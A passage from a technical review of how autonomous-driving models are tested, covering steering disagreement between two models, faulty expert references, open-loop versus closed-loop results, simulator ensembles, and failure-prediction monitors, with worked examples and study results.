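Simulation takes more work and computation than the other automatic methods. Somebody has to reconstruct the road and traffic from the recording, and Song and colleagues describe simulation in which the car's actions affect the scene as computationally demanding and hard to extend to many kinds of scene. A model trained on real footage may also fail because the simulated images look artificial, and different simulators don't always give the same results.

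Zhong and colleagues used a version that needs less computation and no images. Their program takes a planned path and speed, uses a simple vehicle model to calculate how the car would move, and checks whether it would overlap with another road user's predicted position. It assumes that other road users continue as they are, so it may report a collision that a cyclist would have avoided by braking, or miss one caused by another car changing lanes in response.

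### When the reference is at fault

All of these methods compare the two models with a reference that the developer trusts more. Zhong and colleagues found that such a reference can be wrong exactly when it is needed.

The researchers were retraining SimLingo with the help of an expert planner called PDM-Lite, which reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator instead of interpreting camera images. On a standard set of simulated routes, PDM-Lite succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo. Judged by these success rates, PDM-Lite would be right in most disagreements.

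In a preliminary experiment SimLingo drove until it had a collision, and then PDM-Lite took over. The researchers went back to the frames before each takeover, asked PDM-Lite what it would have done there, and calculated where its plan would lead:

| Period | Plans examined | Predicted to collide |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 frames (1 s) before takeover | 5,568 | 43.2% |
| Last 40 frames (2 s) before takeover | 9,565 | 29.6% |
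| First 40 frames (2 s) after takeover | 20,845 | 0.47% |

If the shorter period is the second half of the longer one, and the program evaluated both the same way, about 11% of the plans from the earlier second would have collided. So the expert's plans got much worse as the crash approached.

Part of the reason is that SimLingo had already steered the car into a dangerous position, and in some of these frames there may have been no safe plan left. Those frames shouldn't count as errors by PDM-Lite. Some of the predicted collisions may also be near misses, because the program assumes that other road users don't react.

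PDM-Lite, the expert, also has a real weakness. When it predicts a collision with a moving vehicle, it brakes fully but stays on its original route. In one example, the car was merging into slow traffic and couldn't stop in time, whereas braking and moving sideways avoided the crash. If SimLingo had swerved in that situation, its steering would have differed greatly from PDM-Lite's, and a developer who trusted the expert would have recorded the swerve as SimLingo's mistake.

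Zhong and colleagues changed the expert so that it also tries paths shifted sideways, in steps of 20 centimetres up to 3 metres, and keeps the first one that avoids a collision and stays close enough to the lane. They also hid road users outside SimLingo's camera view from the expert. The new expert drove worse than PDM-Lite, with a success rate of 81.8%. Yet SimLingo succeeded on 73.5% of the routes after training with the new expert's corrections, compared with 66.7% after training with PDM-Lite's. The timing of the takeovers also differed between the two versions, so the change of expert may not account for the whole improvement.

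## From a steering difference to an unsafe drive

Even when a developer knows which of two models steered wrongly, the size of the steering difference is a poor measure of how dangerous the mistake was. The same difference can move a car sideways by a few centimetres or carry it over the lane line, depending mostly on the car's speed and whether the model steers back.

### From degrees to metres

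The earlier conversions from steering angles to distances relied on the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. The same model also gives the change in heading. Suppose two copies of a car start from the same spot at speed $v$. A different model steers each copy, and the two steering-wheel angles differ by a constant $d$ for a time $T$. If $n$ is the steering ratio and $L$ the wheelbase, the cars' headings and sideways positions then differ by about

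$$\Delta\psi\approx\frac{vT}{L}\tan\frac{d}{n},\qquad \Delta y\approx\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\tan\frac{d}{n}.$$

The table uses a gap of 3.33 degrees for one second, which just reaches the MIT threshold. It assumes a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.96 metres. In the last column, the models output equal angles again after the first second, but neither corrects the difference in heading.

| Speed | Sideways difference after 1 s | Heading difference after 1 s | Sideways difference after 2 s |
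|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.8° | 0.20 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.26 m | 1.5° | 0.79 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.59 m | 2.3° | 1.77 m |

The MIT function gives all three rows the same score. In each row, most of the sideways movement happens after the disagreement ends, because by then the two cars point in different directions.

How much movement is safe depends on the road. In the 3.5-metre lane from the earlier example, a car with a steady 3.33-degree error reaches the line after 1.2 seconds at 30 m/s and after 3.5 seconds at 10 m/s. Where roadworks narrow the lane to 2.8 metres, the car reaches the line after 0.9 seconds at 30 m/s. There may be an empty hard shoulder or a lorry beyond the line, and the two steering angles don't indicate which.

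These figures also assume that the model doesn't react to its own drift. Two models might both steer one degree too far left when the car is in the lane centre. The first steers back by five degrees for every metre the car is off-centre, so the car settles 0.2 metres to the left, where the correction cancels the error. The second makes no such correction, so the car crosses the lane line after about two seconds at 30 m/s. On footage from a well-centred drive, the two models output the same angle in every frame, so their disagreement score is zero, although only the first is safe.

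### Three steering networks in a simulator

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) is the main historical test of how steering error relates to unsafe driving. It used three steering networks from the Udacity contest (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) and 90 scenarios generated in a commercial driving simulator. The scenarios varied 32 features, including weather, road shape and buildings, so that every pair of feature values occurred at least once.

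Each network took two tests per scenario. In the open-loop test, it predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average error against the labels was under 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed open-loop only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both | Conflicting verdicts |
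|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the conflicts, the model passed the open-loop test and then left its lane. Chauffeur did this in 57 scenarios and had no reverse cases. Autumn and Komanda had one reverse case each, and in both the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

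These networks drove badly in general. Ul Haq and colleagues stress that large open-loop errors led to lane departures, but this conclusion is less impressive because most small errors did too. Autumn failed the closed-loop test in 84% of all scenarios and in 75% of those where its open-loop error was acceptable, so a good open-loop result lowered the risk only slightly. Many scenarios also had snow, rain or fog, which don't occur in the Udacity test recordings.

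### How small errors add up

In one scenario the network's error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre when the network was driving. Each small error turns the car slightly, and the change in heading remains until something corrects it. Errors that alternate between left and right mostly cancel, but if they all go the same way, the sideways distance grows with the square of time. As the car drifts, the network also receives images from positions that are rare in recordings of human driving, and its errors may be larger on those images.

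A steering error below one degree may be larger than it sounds. Ul Haq and colleagues couldn't find the unit of the contest's steering values and, like Tian and colleagues, assumed the full scale was 25 degrees. If that is the angle of the road wheels, a constant error of one degree moves the example car 1.5 metres sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

The same calculation casts doubt on the 2.5-degree limit. The researchers chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off its proper course, but in the bicycle model a steady error of only 0.67 degrees at the road wheels has the same effect. The open-loop test may therefore have been too lenient, which would explain some of the one-sided pattern. Still, Ul Haq and colleagues report that many conflicts remain when the limit is halved.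 The rank correlation between open-loop error and distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

Comparing an average with a maximum also explains part of the pattern. Suppose that during a one-minute drive, a network's steering is wrong by 10 degrees for three seconds on one bend and by half a degree the rest of the time. Its average error is just under one degree, so it passes the open-loop test even if the car leaves the road on the bend.

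The group also looked for conditions under which the open-loop test, which takes fewer resources, could be trusted. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests conflicted in about 95% of Autumn's scenarios but agreed in slightly more than half of Chauffeur's.

### What carries over to two models

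Ul Haq and colleagues measured error against a label, whereas a disagreement score measures how far apart two models' steering outputs are. Some of the study's findings apply better than others to disagreement scores.

Small, lasting errors remain a danger if the second model is also accurate. On real test recordings, Autumn's average error was 0.85 degrees and Komanda's was about one degree. Two such networks will routinely differ by about a degree, so a useful threshold has to be higher than that. A threshold that high will also exclude many errors of the size that took the car out of its lane.

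A large disagreement between the two systems is less strongly linked to lane departures than a large steering error is. The secondary system may be wrong, or the two systems may have chosen different acceptable routes. In either case, the primary system's drive may be safe.

The MIT function uses one-second windows, which mostly avoids the problem of averaging over a whole scenario. In the example of the bad bend, a second model that steered correctly would produce a high score there, whatever happened in the rest of the minute.

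A live comparison in a moving car can detect some accumulated errors that a comparison on stored footage will miss. When the primary system is steering the car, small errors add up, and the secondary system receives the off-centre view. If the secondary steers back towards the lane centre while the primary doesn't, the difference between their steering commands grows as the car drifts. In footage from a well-centred human drive, neither model ever receives an off-centre view.

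### Newer models that plan paths

Most recent studies concern models that output paths, and the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results persists. Its size depends on the open-loop score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models tested both ways. For seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which could easily be chance. For eight models, a score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. NAVSIM takes a four-second plan for a single recorded moment and checks it for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort.

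This suggests judging a disagreement by what each plan would hit instead of by how far apart the plans are. The evidence is thin, though, because eight models from different research groups differ in many ways, and repeated closed-loop runs of one model can differ by about five points out of 100. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of one model saved during training. The overall safety-aware score and the progress measure rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision measures moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

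*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a ranking can fail. It compares several models in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds scenes from real recordings. Lao Siji is also the name of the team's own model, a retrained version of openpilot's.

| Model | NAVSIM score (open-loop, out of 100) | AlpaSim score (closed-loop, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 |
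| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because garage and Lao Siji had trained in AlpaSim and the others hadn't. But DrivoR, which has the best open-loop score, also came only fourth in one other simulator and fifth in another.

When models that hadn't trained in AlpaSim were tested there, 52 to 68% of their failed scenes ended with the car leaving the road or its route, and 15 to 25% with a front collision that was the model's fault. For Lao Siji, the two causes were about equally common. So as steering improves, a larger share of the remaining failures may involve speed or braking, which a steering gap doesn't measure.

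### Why a brief error can matter at a junction

In *LaWanle*, the same research group (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied turns separately, selecting 269 from three simulators. The plans of four leading models succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns in NAVSIM, but when six models actually drove, they passed 36% of the turns on average. In one simulator, four of the models in the study passed only 33 to 56% of the turns but 87 to 91% of the straight stretches, so they usually recover from small errors on a straight road.

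To find out what goes wrong, the researchers chose turns that a model normally passes and interfered at the junction. In some runs, they moved or rotated the car. In others, they replaced the model's plan with one that led 1.8 metres too far to one side at a point two seconds ahead, then gave control back after half a second. The table shows how many runs then failed. "Retrained openpilot" is a version of openpilot's model that the researchers had trained to make turns.

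| Disturbance | garage | Retrained openpilot | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Car rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Car rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| Wrong plan for 0.5 s, towards the inside | 6 of 16 | 11 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Wrong plan for 0.5 s, towards the outside | 1 of 17 | 3 of 27 | 9 of 44 |

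The wrong plan moved the car sideways by at most 10 centimetres but left it pointing 3 to 6 degrees off course. For garage and the retrained openpilot model, the first plan after control returned never steered back. Half a second of bad steering made up to two in five turns fail in these tests, though it is usually harmless on a straight road. This is a problem for filters such as DiffTest4AV's persistence check, which drop disagreements that end quickly.

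Some dangerous errors were also too small for a threshold to catch. The researchers rotated each plan in failed turns to cancel the car's heading error. In AlpaSim, the typical correction was 0.7 degrees per plan, and two models whose plans differ by that amount would normally count as agreeing. The corrections fixed 7 of garage's 10 failed turns and 9 of the retrained openpilot model's 19. Rotations of the same size in random directions fixed none of garage's failed turns and two of the openpilot model's.

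### Running a flagged moment in a simulator

The most direct way to learn whether a disagreement matters is to rebuild the scene and let each model drive through it, which may also help to decide which model was wrong. Current simulators can generate the camera view from wherever the model steers the car. The turn study suggests a procedure for doing this:

1. Rebuild the road and traffic from the recording.
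2. Replay the human driver's path under the rules for the models. If the human fails, the map or the rules may be at fault. In one simulator the recorded driver "left the road" on 12 turns, by less than 0.8 metres each time.
3. Start each model shortly before the disagreement, from several slightly different positions, headings and speeds.
4. Compare how often each model fails, and in what way.

Several starts are necessary because a single run can be misleading. Gao and colleagues drove 99 of the turns from eight starts, most of which differed by half a metre, three degrees or one metre per second. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23 and 41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. If two equally good models each pass a turn from half of the possible starts, single runs will give them different outcomes half the time, and a developer might conclude that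 one of them is better.

A model may also steer differently on simulated images than on real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated drives to similar real ones and compared each network's average steering error on the two. The errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images. A developer can check for this by running each model on the recorded frames and on their simulated copies. If a model's steering changes noticeably, its crash in the simulator may be due to the images.

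The outcome also depends on the controller, which turns a planned path into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can score well in an open-loop test even if its points are hard for a controller to follow. The car spun in 32 of 433 scenes when the Lao Siji team passed their model's plans straight to AlpaSim's controller, and in none when an extra program adjusted the timing of the plans.

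Traffic is another weak point, because the other cars in AlpaSim replay their recorded movements. A model that stops correctly and then sets off late can be hit from behind by a car whose real driver would have waited.

### When simulators disagree

A drive that is safe in one simulator may be unsafe in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested a lane-keeping model on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG. The simulators differ in how they draw the scene and how the car moves. For example, BeamNG models a deformable car body, and Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the other two.

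The MultiSim method compares results from two simulators while it searches for failures. It describes each road as a list of segment lengths and angles, and creates new roads by combining and altering earlier ones. The model drives every road in both simulators. The search favours roads where the car strays far from the lane centre in both, and by similar distances. It also favours layouts that differ from those already found. A road counts as a failure only if the car ends up more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre in both simulators.

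The researchers then ran each failure in a sample five times in a third simulator, which the search hadn't used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if it happened every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The comparison with single simulators somewhat favours MultiSim, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two and needed only one more. MultiSim's advantage over the earlier method, which is a fairer comparison, is five percentage points. Results also varied greatly with the choice of simulators. For a DAVE-2 network, the third simulator confirmed 99% of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey, but only 55%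 of those found with BeamNG and Udacity.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would disagree, so that the search could skip roads where disagreement was likely. The predicted disagreements lay mostly between the roads the model passed and those it failed. This makes sense because a small difference in physics can change the verdict only when the car is close to the limit. For a flagged moment, how far the car is inside or outside its lane is therefore more informative than the verdict alone. Two simulators are more likely to agree about a car that ends up three metres off-centre than about one 2.3 metres off.

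The choice of simulator can also favour one of the two models. In the turn study, five models each had a simulator that their developers had used to train them or report results. On average, these models passed 64% of the turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. If a developer used AlpaSim to build the primary system but not the secondary, a replay in AlpaSim will probably make the primary look better than it is.

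Simulators, like models, can agree and still be wrong because they share errors. Udacity's simulator and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a failure that depends on how a real car's body flexes might appear in neither. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect in the model, but they didn't test this on a road. MultiSim gives low priority to roads that cause a failure in only one simulator, which is sensible for a search that can generate thousands of other roads. A developer with one flagged moment from a real drive has more reason to investigate such a failure, because the one simulator that shows it may be the only one that models the cause correctly.

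## Disagreement compared with other warning signs of failure

Rebuilding scenes in a simulator is slow, so a developer needs a good way to choose which few moments to rebuild. Steering disagreement is one way, but it requires a second driving model. Several other warning signs need only the primary system, sometimes with a small extra network.

### Warning signs that need no second driving model

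| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model comparison | The same footage, given to two different models | The gap between their steering |
| Copies of one model | The same footage, given to several networks trained from different random starts | The spread of their outputs |
| Repeated runs (dropout) | The same image, given many times to one network with random units switched off | The spread of its outputs |
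| Unfamiliarity detector | The image, or the driving model's internal features | How unlike the training data it is |
| Trained failure predictor | Images, internal features or planned paths, with examples of past failures | An estimated risk of failure |

Copies of a model have the same design and training data. They learn nearly the same steering for common scenes, but their outputs differ more in rare scenes, where the data constrains them less. Because their developers made the same choices for all of them, copies should differ less in driving style than two companies' models do, which means fewer flags for harmless differences. But copies also learn the same mistakes from the data, and a second model trained on other recordings may expose some of those. Dropout approximates a set of copies with less computation and has the same weakness.

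The usual detector of unfamiliar images is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving reconstructs a sunny road well and a snowstorm badly, so it can flag a snow-covered road even when two driving models agree on the wrong steering angle. But it has no information about steering, so it also flags unusual but harmless images and misses steering mistakes on ordinary roads, where two models can disagree.

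A trained failure predictor can detect errors that both models make. If both steer toward the divider at every lane split of a certain kind, their steering disagreement is zero, but a predictor that has learned from enough examples can flag such splits. The predictor needs those examples, though, while comparing two models requires no record of past failures and may reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has recorded.

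### Early tests on steering networks

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a failure predictor for their own driving model, which output steering and speed from video. They used a third of about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland to train the driving model, a third to train the predictor and a third to test both. They needed separate data for the predictor because a network's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

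The driving model counted as failing if it would differ from the human driver by more than a fixed limit within two seconds. The loosest limits were 10 degrees at the steering wheel and 5 km/h in speed. The failure predictor was better than dropout at choosing when to hand control to a person. But the driving model wasn't given the route, so it often failed at intersections. A predictor can therefore do well on such data partly by recognising intersections.

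Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) later compared more of these methods in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used recordings of 265 failures from Udacity's simulator, in which networks of the DAVE-2 type had driven off the track. Some failures happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others happened in sunshine with networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty. The group set each method's threshold from its scores on sunny laps, then checked whether a warning came one, two or three seconds before each failure.

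The table gives averages over all conditions and warning times. The $F_3$ score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that gives recall more weight:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 copies | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| 50 copies | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| Autoencoder | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
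| Maps of which pixels affect the steering | 24% | 88% | 66% | Far longer |

Five copies of the driving network predicted failures better than 32 dropout runs and took less time. Their recall was 100% one second before the failure, 97% at two seconds and 84% at three. Each network occupied only 4.7 MB, though, and five copies of a modern planner would take up much more memory.

The autoencoder was SelfOracle, the detector introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Its recall was 95% in the most extreme weather but 57% for the faulty networks, which failed on familiar sunny roads. The five copies had recall of 100% and 92%, respectively.

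These results probably make all the methods look better than they are. Grewal and colleagues report each method's results at the threshold that worked best on the test failures. They also counted false alarms on sunny laps, so for failures in bad weather, a program that only detected bad weather would have scored well too. Detecting bad weather can't explain how well the copies did with the faulty networks, because those networks drove in sunshine.

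The results for the faulty networks have another possible explanation. The recordings came from earlier work and the group trained new networks for its copies, so the copies were apparently tested on recordings of a different network's driving. Just before a car leaves the track, its camera is already in an unusual position. The copies may have disagreed because they had rarely trained on views from such positions, regardless of what caused the other network to fail. If so, they were detecting the drift more than its cause. Detecting drift is still useful, but this may explain why the warnings were less reliable three seconds ahead.

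### Copies of modern planners

Disagreement between copies of a model has been a much worse warning sign with end-to-end planners. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested warning signs on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They counted a plan as a collision if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds, as 7 to 8% of plans would. They retrained the planning parts of two planners, UniAD and VAD, five times each from different random starts and measured how widely the endpoints of the five planned paths were spread.

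| Warning sign | AUROC, UniAD | AUROC, VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter among five copies | 0.599 | 0.627 |
| Scatter under dropout | 0.640 | Not tested |
| Rule: does the plan overlap a predicted road user? | 0.786 | 0.716 |
| The same rule, with a vote among five copies | 0.815 | 0.700 |
| Trained monitor | 0.903 | 0.907 |

The scatter was only slightly better than guessing at predicting failure. The five-copy vote got most of its value from the collision rule, which did about as well with a single planner. The trained monitor combined the planner's internal features with other road users' predicted positions relative to the plan.

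Part of the reason is the kind of failure. Five copies of a model can all make the same mistake, such as planning to pass too close to a cyclist. Their planned positions can also differ by several metres on an empty road because they choose different speeds, so this wasn't a pure test of steering.

The copies also shared the parts of the planner that detect objects. If they missed a parked car, none of the five plans would account for it. Xiong and colleagues found that, depending on the planner, 11 to 21% of collisions involved an object the planner hadn't detected. A separately built planner might detect the object and steer around it, so a second model would probably help most in these cases.

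The scatter score may also have missed some useful disagreement. The collision labels appear to come from the original planner's path, while the scatter measures only how much the five copies differ from each other. If all five copies avoid a cyclist and the original doesn't, the scatter is small. The distance between the original's plan and the copies' plans would show this disagreement, but the study doesn't report it.

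Even the trained monitor detected only 34 to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner, when allowed one false alarm every two minutes. In a simulator, braking automatically on its warnings reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, but every scenario was dangerous, so the test did not penalize unnecessary braking.

Some planners can produce many different plans without extra copies of the model. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that turns random noise into paths and can generate 128 candidates for each frame. It ran only slightly slower than the planner it was based on, at 29 frames a second compared with 33. A rule that stopped the car when the candidates' speeds varied too much raised the driving score by 1.7% on one simulated benchmark. On a harder one, the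 rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and the score didn't improve. Wintel and colleagues used speed rather than steering because the simulator's route points already fix where the car should go.

A planner can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a test in which a car hit a pedestrian in its lane. The uncertainty in the planner's scores for its candidate plans gave no sustained warning, but a system that checked the planned path for conflicts stopped in time. A second model might also have planned to stop, but if both models had kept the wheel straight, a steering disagreement score would not have flagged the collision either.

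### An audit of failure monitors

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues asked whether a monitor needs access to a planner's internal features. They trained small networks to predict VAD's failures on nuScenes. One network received 24 numbers available from outside the planner: nine for the vehicle's state, three for the driving command (such as "turn left") and twelve for the six points of the planned path. Another received 512 numbers from inside the planner, and a third received both sets.

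| Failure to predict | Outside information | Internal features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human's on average | 0.924 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10° off | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| Plan touches the edge of the road | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.703 | 0.705 | Not reported |

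All figures are AUROCs. Adding the internal features to the outside information never clearly improved the results. This is good news for anyone who wants to monitor a system without access to its code, as the MIT group did with Autopilot.

The first three results are less surprising because the planned path is both an input to the monitor and part of the definition of failure. If the plan contains a burst of acceleration that is rare among human drivers, the monitor can predict that the plan will end up far from the human's path. The last two failures depend on the positions of the road edge and other road users, which the outside monitor didn't receive. It scored lower on those failures, but the internal features still offered no clear advantage.

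Unfamiliarity was almost useless for detecting VAD's failures. The audit measured how much the planner's internal image features differed from those in training. In detecting plans that were far from the human's path or would cause a collision, this measure had an AUROC of 0.500 with the front camera's features and 0.526 with features describing the scene from above. It worked better for the lane-mapping software in the audit, with an AUROC of 0.729, so its value depends on the task.

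None of these experiments used a second driving model. In the audit, "disagreement" means the distance between VAD's path and the human driver's. The audit's results therefore don't directly measure how well a gap between two models predicts failure, but they reveal a problem that such a gap is likely to share.

### Hard roads and failing models

As mentioned earlier, the driving command alone predicted VAD's heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, simply because turns are harder than straight roads.

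An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 windows are on straight roads and 2% of those are failures, while the other 200 are in turns and 20% of those are failures. A "monitor" that flags every turn finds 40 of the 56 failures, a recall of 71%, and flags 160 of the 944 ordinary windows, or 17%. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{0.71+(1-0.17)}{2}\approx 0.77.$$

Yet among the 200 turns, it can't separate the 40 failures from the 160 ordinary windows at all.

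The better monitors in the audit had the same weakness on strongly curved paths, for both heading and sideways errors. The best AUROC for sideways errors fell to about 0.70 on these paths, even though such errors occurred in 52.5% of frames there, compared with 24.7% on nearly straight paths. The monitors had largely learned to recognize hard roads and were much worse at identifying which attempts at them would fail.

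A disagreement score could predict takeovers in bends without ever identifying a steering mistake. A useful test would be to measure how well Autopilot's own steering angle and the car's speed predict the disengagements in the MIT data. If they predict them nearly as well as the second network does, the network adds little.

Besides calculating the AUROC separately for each kind of road, a developer can train a small monitor to predict failures from the car's speed, the driving command and the primary system's planned path, then add the disagreement score as an input. If the monitor's predictions improve on the same test clips, the second model adds useful information that the other inputs lack. Comparing the disagreement score with the small monitor is not enough to test this, because a score that is weaker on its own may still catch failures that the monitor misses.

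### Whether a second model is worth the cost

Research on language models gives some reason to expect that a second model can expose confident mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer questions and measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of each answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of almost equally accurate models on trivia questions, however, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. The method may not transfer to steering, because it requires probabilities and many steering networks output only a single angle. Checking whether the two language models gave the same answer also worked on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.76, but a multiple-choice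 question has only one right answer, while several steering angles may be acceptable. The second language model was also at least as accurate as the first in every pair, unlike the MIT group's steering network.

No study appears to have compared disagreement between two independently built driving models with disagreement between copies of one model, dropout, unfamiliarity detectors and trained failure predictors on equal terms. The closest experiments used copies of one model, which have far more in common than two companies' models. A fair comparison would test every method on the same recordings, define failure independently of the methods, and let each method flag the same amount of footage. The most informative result would be the number of failures that only one method found. For example, if a second model found 40 of 100 failures but a simple monitor had already found 35 of those 40,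 the second model would add five.

Whether disagreement is worth using also depends on what a developer already has. Running an older version of the software or an open-source model on stored footage takes little more than computing time, so finding even a few extra failures could justify it. Building a new driving model just for comparison is much harder to justify before trying a monitor based on speed, command and planned path. That monitor is tiny, and recordings of human driving can supply its training labels, although these will count some paths as failures when the planner's choice was different from the human's but equally safe.
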